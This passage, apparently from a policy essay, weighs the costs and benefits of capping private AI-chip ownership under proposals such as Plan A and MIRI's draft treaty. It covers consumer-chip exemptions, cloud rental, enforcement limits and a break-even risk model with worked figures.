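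Alexander also points out that people already accept a lot of monitoring. Banks check whom their customers pay. OpenAI staff debated whether to report a user to the police months before that person killed eight people in Canada. Plan A would reduce this kind of monitoring by requiring consumer AI services to keep no record of what users write.

### Liberty and concentrated power

Critics doubt that governments would keep the parts of the plan that limit their own power. One argues that any plan to control AI while spreading power widely has a similar version that leaves the power with whoever runs it. American and Chinese officials could adopt the inspections and the ban on open-weight models but leave out the privacy rules. Alexander shares some of this worry. One of the plan's writers replied that the same could happen under nearly every alternative, and that Plan A would still work reasonably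 well without the ban on open-weight models.

That ban also matters to people who never run a model at home, because a medium-sized company can run an open-weight model on its own servers and a small cloud company can offer one with strong privacy. The critic compares this to encryption, arguing that if many ordinary people use a private tool, the police can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and the tool stays available to anyone who needs it later.

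A more practical objection is that either government could cripple the other's economy by halting chips, with no agreed procedure for settling disputes first. No instrument can show that an AI system is about to become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. A government might therefore misjudge the danger, or it might halt the chips for reasons unrelated to AI. By Brynjolfsson and colleagues' method, losing AI services for a month would cost American consumers about $15 billion, and businesses would have further losses.

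As a partial solution, Aguirre suggests that a chip could require signed permission from a minimum number of authorities, such as three out of five, so that no single government could shut it down. But the other authorities could then also overrule one that had noticed a real danger.

### Creeping thresholds

Other critics expect any limit to spread to ordinary computers. Chipmakers would design products just below the limit, those products would become the cheapest way to do AI, and officials would then tighten the rule. The first step is realistic, since Nvidia has already designed chips for China that fall just below US export limits.

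A fixed limit on computing power could also come to cover ordinary computers as chips improve. If the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips kept growing at the current 49% a year, the price of computing power equal to 16 H100s would fall from $500,000 to about $9,300 in ten years, which is what a good workstation costs. The treaty's restrictions on chip research might prevent that, but civilians would still lose out if the restrictions also slowed improvements in gaming and workstation chips.

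In the 1990s, by contrast, American officials raised their limit on computer exports almost a thousandfold as computers improved. But they were trying to stop other countries from getting supercomputers, and they gave up control of machines they thought they could no longer track. An official who believed that a small cluster could end civilization would be much less willing to raise the limit.

A tight limit would also be hard to enforce. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is about a six-hundredth of that. Governments could still track new chips from the factory and monitor known data centers, but they would have to find small hidden clusters through sales records, informants and searches. The critics' fear of intrusive enforcement is therefore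 much more reasonable for MIRI's limit than for one of 10,000 H100s.

### Leaving consumer chips out

Exempting consumer chips would remove much of this conflict. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* bases its case for an exemption largely on the cards that people already own. Governments couldn't realistically recall these, so a ban on new cards would burden every new buyer but hardly hamper an attacker, who could use an old one. The paper concludes that the benefits of such a ban would probably not justify the administrative work, lost trade and lost access to computing.

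One proposal includes two inexpensive precautions. Officials could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of gaming cards went to ordinary consumers. Governments could also put a small tax on features such as fast networking or the ability to run any program, which would encourage companies to sell chips more like those in games consoles. Most gamers might not mind, but scientists who simulate proteins on gaming cards would have to pay the tax because they need to run their own programs.

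The argument for the exemption is weaker on malicious use. Its supporters expect that attackers with a few gaming cards could not obtain powerful models, and that whoever has the most computing power will have the best AI and can use it to protect everyone else. But developers still publish strong open-weight models, and the best model that fits on a single gaming card is only about a year behind the frontier. As long as that continues, the exemption leaves attackers with useful tools, so its supporters have to count on better defenses or on limits to what developers publish.

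The exemption probably helps governments less. IAPS thinks that if China could make enough of its own AI chips, Chinese organizations would have little reason to fill data centers with gaming cards, except in the short term.

### Renting instead of owning

A proposal from August 2026 would let small users keep their access to powerful chips without owning any. Barnett recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent through the cloud instead. The chips would then stay in a small number of large data centers that governments can track, which would make it easier to restrict AI later if necessary. Barnett doesn't define a small buyer.

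Whether renting is a good substitute depends on how much someone uses the chip. Suppose an H100 costs $30,000 to buy and $3 an hour to rent. Ignoring electricity and repairs, renting becomes more expensive after 10,000 hours. A laboratory that used the chip one day a week would reach that point in about eight years, and one that ran it constantly would reach it in 14 months.

University researchers may find it hard to switch to cloud computing even if renting is cheaper, since 85% of those in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no budget for it. Grants that pay for a machine would have to pay for rented time instead. A hospital might be unable to send patient data to a cloud company, and any customer would depend on that company's prices and rules.

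Requiring people to rent AI chips protects against misuse better than a limit on ownership alone, because a cloud company can check who its customers are and close an account. It doesn't stop people who use gaming cards or stolen accounts. People who use AI chips only occasionally would probably lose less under this restriction than under any other, and some would save money.

### A break-even model

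A simple model helps to show where these people disagree. A cap is worth its cost in a given year if

p × s × D > C

Here p is the chance that a catastrophe would happen that year without the cap, s is the share of that risk the cap prevents, D is the damage in dollars, and C is what civilians lose in a year. Dividing both sides by s × D gives the lowest chance at which the cap pays:

break-even chance = C / (s × D)

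Suppose that the damage would be $20 trillion, a little under a fifth of the world's yearly output, and that the cap prevents 20% of the risk. Both figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured either. A cap that costs $500 billion a year then needs a yearly chance above

500 billion / (0.2 × 20 trillion) = 12.5%

For a cap that costs $10 billion a year, the required yearly chance of such a catastrophe is only 0.25%. Over ten years, a yearly chance of 12.5% means about a 74% chance of at least one catastrophe, while 0.25% means about 2.5%.

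The two costs, $10 billion and $500 billion, are also illustrative, but they roughly match actual proposals. Ten billion dollars is about 5% of what buyers spent on AI chips in 2025, which fits Alexander's guess that registration and inspections would raise prices by a few percent. If users kept their spending constant, a freeze on AI chips could cost them about $700 billion a year by its tenth year, passing $500 billion some years earlier.

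| Yearly cost | Cap prevents 1% of the risk | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| $500 billion | never pays | 50% | 12.5% | 5% |
| $1.9 trillion | never pays | never pays | 47.5% | 19% |

The share of the risk that a cap would prevent matters as much as the chance of catastrophe, but people argue about it much less. Suppose that a tenth of the risk comes from attackers who would need more chips than the cap allows, and that the cap stops half of them. It then prevents 5% of the risk, and a cap costing $500 billion would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of catastrophe were above 50%.

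If cheaper protections, such as safeguards on hosted models, DNA screening and faster software updates, removed half of the risk first, the cap could prevent only half as much. The $500 billion cap would then be worth its cost only if the original chance was above 25%.

A cap that only delays an attack is worth even less. If people discount future harm by 3% a year, postponing a $20 trillion catastrophe by two years is worth about 6% of the damage, or $1.2 trillion. The delay is worth more if defenders use the two years well.

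### Extinction

Most people who support strict limits would consider the $20 trillion figure far too low. Valuing each of the world's 8.2 billion people at $1 million, much less than American agencies use, puts the damage from human extinction at $8,200 trillion. If 20% of the risk is prevented, the $500 billion cap breaks even at a yearly chance of extinction of only about one in 3,300, and the $10 billion cap at about one in 160,000. Counting future generations would lower both break-even chances further.

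*If Anyone Builds It* makes the same argument without numbers. It says that if the limit on private chip ownership is too low, a few people can't finish interesting projects, but if it is too high, everyone dies. This argument is persuasive when applied to someone who wants more than eight H100s at home. It is less persuasive when applied to a treaty that also restricts research and limits training at universities, because setting those limits too low would do much more harm.

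The argument also assumes that the cap works. If attackers or AI developers can get around it completely, it prevents none of the damage, however large that damage would be.

Krueger, MIRI and the AI Futures Project worry about people misusing AI, but much of their concern is about AI that escapes human control. Preventing that means stopping the creation of stronger models, which a limit on large groups of chips could do fairly well. It is therefore consistent to think that such a limit is justified by the risk of extinction and that it would do little about criminals using existing models. Gaming cards contribute little to frontier training, so extinction risk from new models is not a good reason to restrict them.

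### Decisions that are hard to undo

The model treats each year separately, although some choices limit what governments can do later. Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI by how reversible they are. Better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. AI chips scattered among unknown owners are hard to track down. Since nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, Barnett recommends acting early, mostly by tracking chips rather than stopping AI.

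Extending the model slightly shows why the cost of acting early matters. Suppose governments will learn in five years whether AI is dangerous enough to need strict limits, and can impose them only if they have prepared. As before, the limits would prevent 20% of a $20 trillion loss, or $4 trillion. Preparing costs $10 billion a year, or $50 billion in total, so it pays if the chance of needing the limits is above 1.25%. An immediate cap costs $500 billion a year, or $2.5 trillion over the same period, so it pays only if that chance is above 62.5%. Irreversibility is therefore a much better argument for keeping records of who owns AI chips than for an immediate rollback.

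Civilian losses can be permanent as well. If governments closed the advanced chip factories and the engineers who worked there found other jobs, rebuilding the industry could take many years. Governments may also keep inspection powers after the reason for them has gone.

### Who pays

The model adds up dollar losses without accounting for who bears them. A $10 billion loss would come to about $1.20 per person if spread across everyone on Earth, but $10,000 each if it fell on a million researchers and small companies. During the shortages of car and memory chips, manufacturers put the scarce chips into their most expensive products, and poorer buyers went without.

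One way to include this is to give poorer people's losses more weight. If half of a $500 billion loss fell on people with a fifth of the average income, and each of their dollars counted five times, the loss would count as $1.5 trillion. The break-even chance would rise from 12.5% to 37.5%. But a catastrophe would hurt poor people too, and giving those losses extra weight would lower the break-even chance again. Governments could also compensate people who lose out, as Krueger proposes to do for owners of AI chips.

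Political power is harder to share than money. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would make the main decisions, at least at first, and other countries could join later. A hospital in a third country would have to follow rules that its own government had little part in writing.

### Harm from the cap itself

Enforcing a cap could also cause a disaster. MIRI's draft would let countries use cyberattacks or military force, in emergencies or after other methods failed, against a state or group trying to build superintelligence. A strike on a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. A cap could also slow down defenders who need computing power to find software flaws or design vaccines. If q is the yearly chance that the cap causes such a disaster and E is the damage, the condition becomes

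p × s × D > C + q × E

Suppose the $10 billion cap adds a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that costs $20 trillion. The cap's expected cost rises from $10 billion to $210 billion, and the break-even chance from 0.25% to 5.25%. The civilian loss that people usually argue about would then be less than a twentieth of the total cost.

For someone who expects extinction, the price of computers hardly matters if the cap could also lead to extinction, for example through a nuclear war, because the damage on both sides is so large. If the yearly extinction risk is 1%, a cap that prevents a fifth of it removes 0.2 percentage points, and it would do more harm than good if enforcing it added more than that. Supporters of strict limits reply that countries may fight over superintelligence even without a cap, and that an agreement with inspections makes such a war less likely. If they are right, q is negative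 and the cap is worth more than the basic model suggests.
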